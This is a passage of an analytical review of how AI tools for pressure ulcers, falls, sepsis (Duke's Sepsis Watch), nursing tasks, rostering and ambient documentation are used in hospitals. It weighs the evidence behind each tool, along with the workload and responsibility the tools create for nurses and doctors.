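| More than 48 hours after it | 18 |
| Never | 27 |

Nurses wrote plans for 29 flagged patients before the alert and for 43 of the 300 patients whom the model never flagged, so an alert for the patient cannot have prompted half of the 144 plans. Of the other 99 flagged patients, 72 (73%) got a plan after the alert, 54 of them within two days. Without a control group, nobody knows how many of these 72 plans the nurses would have written anyway. Some of the 18 later plans, in particular, may have followed a change in the patient's condition.

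Many of the early plans were early because of the timetable. A patient admitted at 3 pm could have a plan by 5 pm, while the model made its first prediction the next morning. In 21 of the 29 cases, that first prediction agreed with the nurse. Nurses also identified 43 patients whom the software had not flagged, which Spoon and colleagues find reassuring. This suggests that the nurses were still thinking for themselves, though the pilot didn't record whether those patients were really at risk.

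A plan also does not guarantee that a patient receives preventive care. During the pilot, the project team noticed that some patients had a green tick beside their names even though their plans contained no preventive measures. They changed the software so that the tick appeared only when a plan listed measures. The pilot did not measure how often nurses turned patients or how many patients developed ulcers.

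Several other things could have raised the figures. The developers took part in 35 stand-up meetings and ran ten teaching sessions, support that a hospital buying the software might not get. They also lowered the alert threshold and added new risk factors partway through. A month before the pilot, the hospital had introduced new pressure-reducing mattresses, so even a fall in ulcers would have been hard to attribute to the software.

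The meetings did help when nurses doubted that the protocol fitted a particular patient. Some nurses at first thought the software was meant to detect existing ulcers, and disagreed with the warning when a flagged patient's skin looked healthy. After someone went through the patient's risk factors with them, most accepted the warning. Many wanted the software itself to list those factors, and 45% of the 55 nurses who answered a questionnaire asked for more explanation.

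### Falls, hand hygiene and catheter infections

For other preventive protocols, the recent evidence is mostly about spotting risk or measuring behaviour. *Investigating the Implementation and Impact of AI-Assisted Fall Prevention in Hospitals*, the plan for a Swedish study, cites an estimate that hospitals could prevent 20% to 30% of inpatient falls, which limits what any tool can achieve. If 3% of patients fall and a perfect tool prevents a quarter of those falls, a trial needs about 7,100 patients in each group to detect the reduction reliably. Gervasi, Perego and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients*, evaluated a camera system among 362 patients at an Italian hospital. At a 3% fall rate, that many patients would have about 11 falls.

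*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Video Monitoring for Inpatient Fall Prevention* compares patients from before and after a South Korean hospital installed AI video monitoring. There were fewer falls afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier patients came from 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic had changed how hospitals worked, so even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret. The study recommends that such systems recognise risky behaviour before a fall as well as detect falls, because an alert after a fall comes too late to prevent it.

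Hospitals are already adopting commercial systems without waiting for trials. Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) reports that the American health system Emory extended its alerts after a pilot reported fewer falls. Pilots can overstate the benefit if a hospital chooses wards that have just had unusually many falls, because falls there would probably have decreased without the software.

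*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Machine Learning Model* describes a model that predicts falls from patient records. It identified 46% of the patients who fell and correctly cleared 86% of those who did not, in test data where one patient in six had fallen. On a ward where 2% of patients fall, a model with the same accuracy would flag nine of the 20 fallers among 1,000 patients and miss the other 11. It would also flag about 137 patients who would not fall, so nurses would have to supervise about 16 patients for each one who was going to fall.

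The review *Artificial intelligence for monitoring hand hygiene compliance in healthcare settings* cites an average compliance of 38.7% among health workers, with studies ranging from 5% to 89%. Part of that spread may come from how compliance was measured, because people wash their hands more often when they know that someone is watching. *Leveraging AI-driven nudge theory to enhance hand hygiene compliance* cites a study in which badges that sound when the wearer misses a chance to clean their hands raised compliance by 30%. Starting from 38.7%, that would mean about 50% if the rise is relative and 69% if it is in percentage points. Because the badges monitor continuously, the observer effect is part of the treatment for as long as people wear them. Infections would have to be counted separately to find out whether they also fall.

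For infections from catheters in large veins, researchers have mainly built prediction models. *Artificial intelligence-driven prediction and interpretation of central line-associated bloodstream infections in ICU* uses past intensive care records, so it cannot show whether staff using the model would prevent more infections. It cites rates of 0.8 to 5.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use. A unit with ten such catheters in daily use would have between three and 21 infections a year. At the lower rate, a tool that prevented a third of them would prevent one infection a year, which no single unit could distinguish from chance. Researchers are therefore likely to keep measuring compliance, so they need to measure it well.

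### Prompting one prescriber or showing the whole team

The tools in Shanghai, Michigan, Cleveland and Tennessee are aimed at the doctor who writes the order. This suits clot prevention in one respect, because a drug cannot start without an order and everyone knows that writing it is the doctor's job. But the drug protects the patient only if someone gives it, and the Michigan and Cleveland studies counted orders rather than doses given. If doctors order a drug for 90% of the patients who need it and nurses give it on time to 85% of those, compliance is 77%. A prompt that raised ordering to 96% would bring compliance to 82%, while better delivery could raise it by more than twice as much.

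Some hospitals divide the work among more staff. *Implementation outcomes of a VTE prevention and management system* describes a group of Chinese hospitals and health centres where software gathers the patient's details, a nurse assesses the risk, the system alerts a doctor to review and approve the orders, and the nurse carries them out. Each person has a defined step, so it is clear who needs to act next. *Closing the Gap in Thromboprophylaxis* (Bayraktar-Ekincioglu, 2026) reports that a programme combining staff education, decision tools, feedback on performance and pharmacists significantly increased prescribing in line with guidelines. Because the programme combined these four changes, it is unknown how much the software contributed.

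Shared displays should help most when a step depends on two people. The Rotterdam list showed all the nurses which patients still lacked a plan. For ventilators, Yildirim and colleagues propose a screen on which nurses, therapists and doctors can see which patients are ready for each test and which have had it. They cite an earlier dashboard of eligible patients that may have modestly shortened time on the ventilator, although staff did not carry out the two tests any more often. In Shanghai, too, the outcome improved but measured compliance did not. Chance could explain the dashboard result, and so could better coordination, since nurses and therapists who test the same patients at the same time would help more patients without either group doing more tests.

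No study described here has compared a prescriber alert with a shared display for the same protocol, so the case for the display rests on the fieldwork and the one dashboard. As with a shared summary, everyone may overlook what a shared list leaves out. Rotterdam's nurses wrote 43 plans without an alert, and that practice is worth protecting. A list that everyone can see may also leave each person assuming that a colleague will act. This was simple to remedy in Rotterdam because a nurse could write the plan alone. A ventilator list would also have to show when the therapist is coming, which nurses and therapists mostly settled by word of mouth at the hospitals Yildirim and colleagues studied.

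## Observation, interviews and surveys where the tools are in use

At the stand-up meetings in Rotterdam, someone had to wheel in the computer, go through the list and explain the warnings to doubtful nurses. Trials rarely measure this work. Researchers who observe or interview staff can find out who does it and whether that person has the time and authority to do it. One of the fullest accounts comes from Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, which put a machine-learning model for sepsis into daily use in November 2018, when few hospitals had tried one.

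### Sepsis Watch and the nurses on the phone

Duke had first tried pop-up alerts in the patient record. For some high-risk patients the alert fired more than 100 times a day, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. According to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, the clinicians who planned the replacement suspected that alert fatigue made front-line staff the wrong people to receive the warnings. They instead assigned nurses from the rapid response team to review each warning and then phone a doctor.

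Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) helped to build the system, called Sepsis Watch, and describe it in *The Human Body is a Black Box*. Every hour, the model estimated how likely each adult in the emergency department was to meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. The rest of the work fell to people:

1. A nurse watched a tablet, away from the emergency department. Patients with a risk above 60% appeared on red cards and patients who already met the criteria on black ones.
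2. The nurse read the patient's chart and phoned the attending doctor.
3. The doctor decided whether to treat for sepsis. The nurse had no authority to diagnose or treat.
4. If the doctor decided to treat, the nurse checked that staff completed each step and phoned again if something was missing.

Duke's clinicians thought sepsis care failed mostly after detection, because the US government's quality measure requires dozens of steps within six hours. Much of the software therefore tracked treatment.

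The model's precision at the 60% threshold was 20%, so a nurse who followed the rules made about five red-card calls for every patient who went on to meet the criteria. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. The nurses had developed their own ways to make the calls welcome. They saved up patients from one area of the department for a single call and avoided calling just before a shift change. Many opened by asking whether it was a good time, or mentioned something from the chart to show they had read it.

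In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this repair work. The new system had disrupted habits about who tells whom what, and the nurses repaired them, partly by managing doctors' feelings. They argue that hospitals tend to overlook and undervalue such work. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk with two Duke staff members, also describes the disruption as one of social norms and expectations.

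The doctors found phone calls harder to ignore and less tiring than pop-ups, but disruptive, especially when the calls gave them no new information. One doctor had noticed that ordering blood cultures, a test for bacteria in the blood, reliably led to a call an hour later. The model had picked up the doctor's own suspicion of infection from the order, and the call repeated it. CONCERN's icon, by contrast, alerted doctors to nurses' worries.

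Only attendings received the calls, and they then had to find the resident and the bedside nurse and tell them. One attending said that tracking both down would interfere with the department's work.

Staff also lost some of the warning time to delays. Nurses were uneasy about calling an attending when the chart held little information, so they sometimes waited for more. If the doctor was resuscitating another patient, getting through could take another hour or two. Suppose a patient's risk crosses the threshold just after the hourly update, so the nurse sees it an hour later. If the nurse then waits an hour for a blood result and the doctor is busy for two, the delays use up all four hours of the forecast. A direct alert would have arrived sooner, but staff had cancelled most of the earlier direct alerts.

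### Reasons that a log does not record

The time stamps in Duke's software could show that a nurse called late. Interviews showed that she waited because she did not want to present weak evidence to a stranger. Duke's team used the interviews to change the system so that nurses no longer had to call when the chart showed that doctors had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

Interviews and observation are also good for finding workarounds, the unofficial ways staff get past a system that blocks their work. Doctor, Hennrich and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems*, point out that a workaround can endanger patients but can also show designers what to fix. Their study concerns hospital software in general. *The Impact of Digital Transformation on Nursing Professional Experience*, a review,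 uses the term "invisible digital articulation work" for what nurses do to join up systems that do not fit together, such as reconciling conflicting records. A hospital that buys another tool without connecting it to the others adds to this work, which the purchase price does not include.

Another strength of observation and interviews is that they show who has authority. One Duke nurse said she did not argue when a doctor was unworried about sepsis, because the doctor could see the patient and she was looking at a screen. Her caution makes sense, because a screen may not show everything staff use to judge urgency. In *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, a study of three Danish departments, staff relied partly on cues that nobody routinely writes down. But her deference weakens the safeguard, because the system was meant to catch patients whose sepsis the doctor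 had not recognised.

A score can be useful even when doctors distrust it. Some Duke doctors said they watched a flagged patient more closely or ordered tests sooner although they doubted the model. Parsons, Zuiderwijk-van Eijk and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 interview and observation studies in *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*. They also found that clinicians who disagreed with the software often re-examined their own judgment, ordered another test or asked a colleague. However, only eight of the 21 studies covered tools in real use, and in one of the 21 an emergency doctor said that most colleagues ignored the sepsis score. Where disagreement does lead to a conversation, counting how often clinicians accept the advice will understate the tool's value and miss the cost of the extra tests.

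Interviews cannot show how large any of these effects are. Four of the 15 people interviewed at Duke had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, and department leaders had invited all 15 to take part. Even a random sample of eight nurses would completely miss a problem affecting 31% of all such nurses about one time in 20. Sandhu and colleagues also did not measure how many hours the new role took, or from whom. One nurse preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the unit, but other staff still had to do that work.

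They also could not show whether patients did better. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, reports that since the launch Duke has doubled its compliance with the treatment steps for the first three hours of sepsis care. There was no comparison hospital, so the gain could have come from the model, the nurse's follow-up or more attention to sepsis in general. One doctor described being constantly aware of the nurses upstairs and waiting for their call. If that vigilance caused the gain, a hospital could get much of it by having a nurse call doctors from a simpler list.

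Duke's doctors thought the tool would be more useful in community hospitals than in a large teaching hospital. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, have since tested the model in a community setting, the emergency departments of Summa Health. A hospital that adopts the model based on such tests will still need nurses to phone doctors about the patients it flags.

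### Doing a task, deciding and answering for it

Newer software can carry out a chain of steps by itself. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, reviewed 28 reports on such systems and others described in similar terms. They separate three things that people often confuse: who or what performs a task, who decides what care the patient gets, and who is accountable when it goes wrong.

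Most of the reports used old records, invented cases, classrooms or laboratories. Four tested software with real patients.

| Task | What the software did | What staff still did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient reception | Answered patients' questions aloud | Nurses reviewed answers that the software marked as uncertain | Repeated questions in 3.2% of cases, against 14.4% with nurses alone |
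| Phone calls before a procedure | Gave instructions, collected answers, redialled | Nurses reviewed and signed off every call and handled concerns | 8.9 minutes of nursing time, against an estimated 20 in usual care |
| Questioning patients with balance problems | Chose the questions and suggested a diagnosis | Nurses read out the questions and typed in the answers; specialists diagnosed | Same diagnosis as the specialist for 140 of 176 patients |
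| Interview before seeing a specialist | Questioned the patient and wrote a report | Specialists read the report and made all decisions | Consultation of 3.14 minutes, against 4.41 |

Except in the balance study, the software took over asking, listening and writing, and nurses or doctors kept the clinical decisions. In the balance study, nurses still did the talking, but the software chose what to ask. Nurses therefore lose the choice of questions, which depends on experience, but still do the typing.

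In the specialist trial, the software saved the doctor 1.27 minutes per consultation but made the whole process longer. The patient spent 3.51 minutes with the software beforehand, so the two steps together took 6.65 minutes instead of 4.41. The doctor's saving would also disappear if reading the report took 76 seconds outside the consultation. A clinic short of specialists might still accept longer visits for patients to save doctors' time, since patients' time in the waiting room costs the hospital less.

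The researchers calculated the 8.9 minutes for the phone calls from the times at which nurses signed the reports, leaving out gaps of 40 minutes or more between signatures. This excludes breaks, but it could also exclude the most difficult cases. The 20 minutes for usual care was the nurses' own estimate, and the Stanford discharge pilot showed that such estimates can be far from logged times.

The checks varied in quality. At the reception desk, nurses stepped in when the software flagged its own uncertainty, but it failed to flag six of the 40 answers that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful. Even careful nurses could not have caught those six, because the software did not refer them to a nurse. The phone system required a nurse to review every call, and 24 of the 800 calls in its second phase had some reliability problem. Each review took 8.9 minutes, so a nurse who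 did nothing else could sign off about 54 calls in an eight-hour shift and would see one or two faulty ones. People find it hard to stay alert for problems this rare.

A signature therefore shows that somebody had the chance to look. El Arab and colleagues argue that real control also requires enough information, time and competence, and a practical way to stop or correct the system. They found no study that compared ways of assigning responsibility or examined what happened after an AI-related error, who investigated it or how the hospital made amends to the patient. They worry, though they don't present this as a finding, that nurses could be held responsible for output without having the information or authority to control it.

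In the first months of Sepsis Watch, some of Duke's doctors had a related fear and asked the nurses whether they could be sued for malpractice if they declined to treat a flagged patient who then developed sepsis. Modi (2026), in *When AI Becomes Extra Work*, argues that such fears change behaviour. If a hospital tracks how often clinicians override the software and asks for a written reason each time, following the advice becomes the safe choice for the clinician, whether or not it helps the patient. This would look like automation bias in the data, though the hospital's rules would be the cause. Hospitals could avoid some of it by not requiring a written reason when an override is plainly sensible, and by reviewing a sample of accepted recommendations as well as rejected ones.

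### Software that hands out the work

Other tools are designed to change task allocation. Rostering software schedules staff, and task-distribution software assigns tasks during the shift. The evidence about them here is mostly opinion.

Hirsikorpi, Hammarén and colleagues (2026), in *Transformative promise and implementation challenges*, combined 16 studies of how health care managers see AI in management, with 1,099 participants in ten countries. Managers said it helped with recruitment, coordinating work and distributing resources, and cut the time they spent on administration. They also worried about losing control of decisions and about the transparency of the data. All 16 studies relied on interviews or questionnaires and were published between 2021 and 2024, so some of the views are about older software, and some are expectations. Nine in ten participants were managers. They may be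 right that software saves them time on rosters, but the nurses who work the shifts are better placed to judge the rosters.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 nurses in four Chinese provinces and cities between November 2025 and March 2026 for *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses*. They report that scheduling and task-distribution software made roles clearer and strengthened teamwork, but the nurse they quote in support had used AI for something else, organising the questions for a group discussion. They also report that automated scheduling and performance tracking were among the reasons some nurses felt managed by algorithms. Both reactions may be accurate, since a clear list of who does what can be a relief on a chaotic ward but irritate someone used to arranging it with colleagues.

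Hsu suggests going further than these systems by training models on staff profiles, patients' histories and past results, so that software could recommend who should join a patient's team, including the particular specialist who has worked best with these colleagues before. The nearest tested examples are simpler and don't show what happens when software picks the team. In two projects, software predicted which patients needed palliative care, the specialty that relieves symptoms in serious illness, and prompted a consultation. Patients got better access to that care and had fewer later hospital stays. Another system, TeamVision, recorded the speech and positions of 56 teams of nursing students in simulations, and the data were used in the discussion afterwards. Students and teachers rated it useful.

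Records show whom doctors called and how the patient fared, but doctors tend to call people they know. A model trained on these records to choose teams could keep sending work to the same few specialists and leave newcomers with less practice. Software that always gives the next task to the least busy nurse evens out the load, but it also gives each patient more nurses and more handovers. For this reason, Hsu recommends building continuity of care into the model.

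A hospital could test these tools by introducing them ward by ward in random order. It would need to measure overtime, how many different nurses each patient has and how evenly the sickest patients are shared out. It would also need to get the views of the staff on the roster as well as the person who writes it.

### Time saved and work added

The nurses in Zhang and colleagues' study said AI tools made their work easier. They used both the hospital's own warning and decision systems and general chatbots such as DeepSeek and Doubao, which most had taught themselves to use. One said an outline now took a minute or two. Others valued instant answers about drugs or anatomy, particularly in unfamiliar cases, and warnings that let them relax their constant watch over vital signs. Much of the time saved was on reports, literature searches and teaching material, so the gain at the bedside was probably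 smaller than the nurses' enthusiasm suggests.

The same nurses said AI had also created new work. They had to check the chatbots for invented references and wrong drug information, and the warning systems for false alarms. They reworded requests until the chatbot interpreted them correctly, and entered some data twice because old and new systems did not connect. They also had to correct diagnoses that patients had got from their own chatbots. One nurse said AI had taken away none of their responsibilities and had added the duty of watching it for malfunctions.

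Some of the saved time also went into meeting higher standards. One nurse said that a plain leaflet for patients was good enough before AI, but that the requirements now kept rising. Suppose a leaflet used to take an hour and takes 20 minutes with AI. If the ward sister now expects three leaflets, or one polished enough to take an hour, the nurse saves no time. Better leaflets may be worth having, but the hospital can't also count the 40 minutes as spare capacity.

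These accounts come from nurses who had used AI for at least three months, so the study left out anyone who gave up on it earlier. The study cannot show whether the gains or the burdens were larger, and a nurse can report both without contradiction.

Modi attributes the burdens to hospitals adding AI to work that otherwise stays the same. A doctor who already knows that a patient is at risk must still open the alert, check the data behind it and record agreement. Several tools from different companies may each require this. Modi cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported a heavier workload and more exhaustion, even though the alerts had become more accurate. In other work Modi cites, time per note fell while mental fatigue rose. The article is an argument based on other people's studies, many of which show only that AI and strain occur together. Modi accepts that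 some extra work is normal while staff get used to a new system.

Modi proposes mapping the work before installing the software, removing tasks that it makes unnecessary, and settling who decides. This is sound advice, but Sepsis Watch shows its limits. Duke's team spent over two years on the project, involved nurses and doctors from the start and built the workflow around the staff, yet the system still produced phone calls, interruptions and a new job. The redesign gave most of the new work to nurses who had been trained for it, many of whom liked it. That is a considerable improvement on 100 pop-ups a day, but the work still takes up staff time.

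Reports of time saved need the same scrutiny. UCLA Health's *AI Tools are Reducing Burnout and Transforming Patient-Centered Care* gives no figures for burnout, and the nurses it quotes mostly describe what they hope the tools will do. In *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, 12 of 14 nurses thought AI helped reduce missed care, which is care that patients need but do not get. However, some of the tools they praised, such as barcode checks on drugs, are ordinary software, and the study treats the time savings as nurses' perceptions. Duke's trial of record chat timed only one person per task, so it did not measure the time spent by the colleague who receives that person's work on a ward.

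### One person's note is another person's source

A note written by software becomes part of the patient's record, unlike a summary for a single reader, which leaves the record unchanged. The doctor who approves the note saves time, and everyone who later cares for the patient treats it as fact.

Ambient documentation software listens to a conversation and writes the clinical note. Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, interviewed ten first-year doctors at an Irish hospital after simulated orthopaedic ward rounds using Heidi Health, a commercial product. First-year doctors there write all the daily ward-round notes and discharge summaries, on paper charts. Interruptions can delay the notes until the afternoon, and a complicated discharge summary can take over half an hour. Until the notes are written, nurses and physiotherapists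 depend on what the doctors tell them.

One of the doctors hoped that, with the software, "everyone would know the plan from 8am". This is an expectation, since none of the ten had used the product on a real ward. It is reasonable, though some notes would be ready only after 8am. If a round of 15 patients ended at 8am and one doctor took three minutes to check and print each note, the last note would reach the chart at 8.45, still hours earlier than now.

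The doctors expected checking the notes to become a separate job, and one suggested that a single intern could do it for everyone while the others saw to urgent patients. This would save the group time, but the team splits up to see patients on different wards, so the checker may not have heard the conversation. They could still correct a misspelt drug name, but they might not notice that a note has Tuesday where the consultant said Thursday. Either the person who led that part of the round would have to check the notes from it, or the checker would need the recording.

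The doctors noticed only small mistakes in the simulation, such as "axial dressing" for Aquacel, a brand of wound dressing. They worried more about wrong doses and vague follow-up dates. One thought a few typing errors were better than illegible handwriting. Less reassuringly, doctors found omissions and inaccuracies in the Stanford and NYU Langone discharge drafts.

A quick check can save an intern time but lose time for the team, because colleagues help sort out the mistakes it misses. Suppose a careful check takes three minutes per note and a quick one takes one, so the intern saves 30 minutes over 15 notes. Each mistake that a careful check would have caught takes the nurse, the pharmacist and the intern 20 minutes in total to sort out. The team saves ten minutes overall if there is one such mistake in the 15 notes, but loses ten if there are two, and most of that loss may fall on the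 nurse and the pharmacist. Timing only the intern would show a saving of 30 minutes in both cases. These figures also leave out any harm to a patient if nobody notices a mistake.

Notes that are ready sooner can help the next reader even when they save the writer little time. Zhang and colleagues cite an Australian project in which clinic letters were ready almost eight days sooner with AI, and transcription cost about 17,000 Australian dollars less. A family doctor benefits from getting the letter a week earlier, however long the specialist spent checking it. But these letters go in one direction, while a ward plan usually goes back and forth between staff.

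When the intern gives the nurse a verbal update, the nurse can reply that the patient was confused in the night or has not kept her tablets down. If the note replaces the update, the nurse gets the plan sooner, but the intern may not learn these things. The recording also contains only what people say aloud, so if a doctor notices a swollen leg and doesn't mention it, it will be missing from the note unless somebody adds it by hand.

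Software for nurses' own handovers raises the same questions. UCLA Health, an American hospital group, has been developing an end-of-shift report that summarises what nurses have charted and the goals for the next shift, and a summary for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. Both were still being evaluated when UCLA Health described them. Most of the shift summaries in Stanford's early pilot were unusable, which is a reason for patience. Newer models may do much better, but they will still work only from the chart.

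Hospitals could keep a few minutes of bedside conversation at handover and use the draft as a checklist. To judge the result, they would have to time both the outgoing and incoming nurses and count how often the incoming nurse has to call the outgoing one at home.
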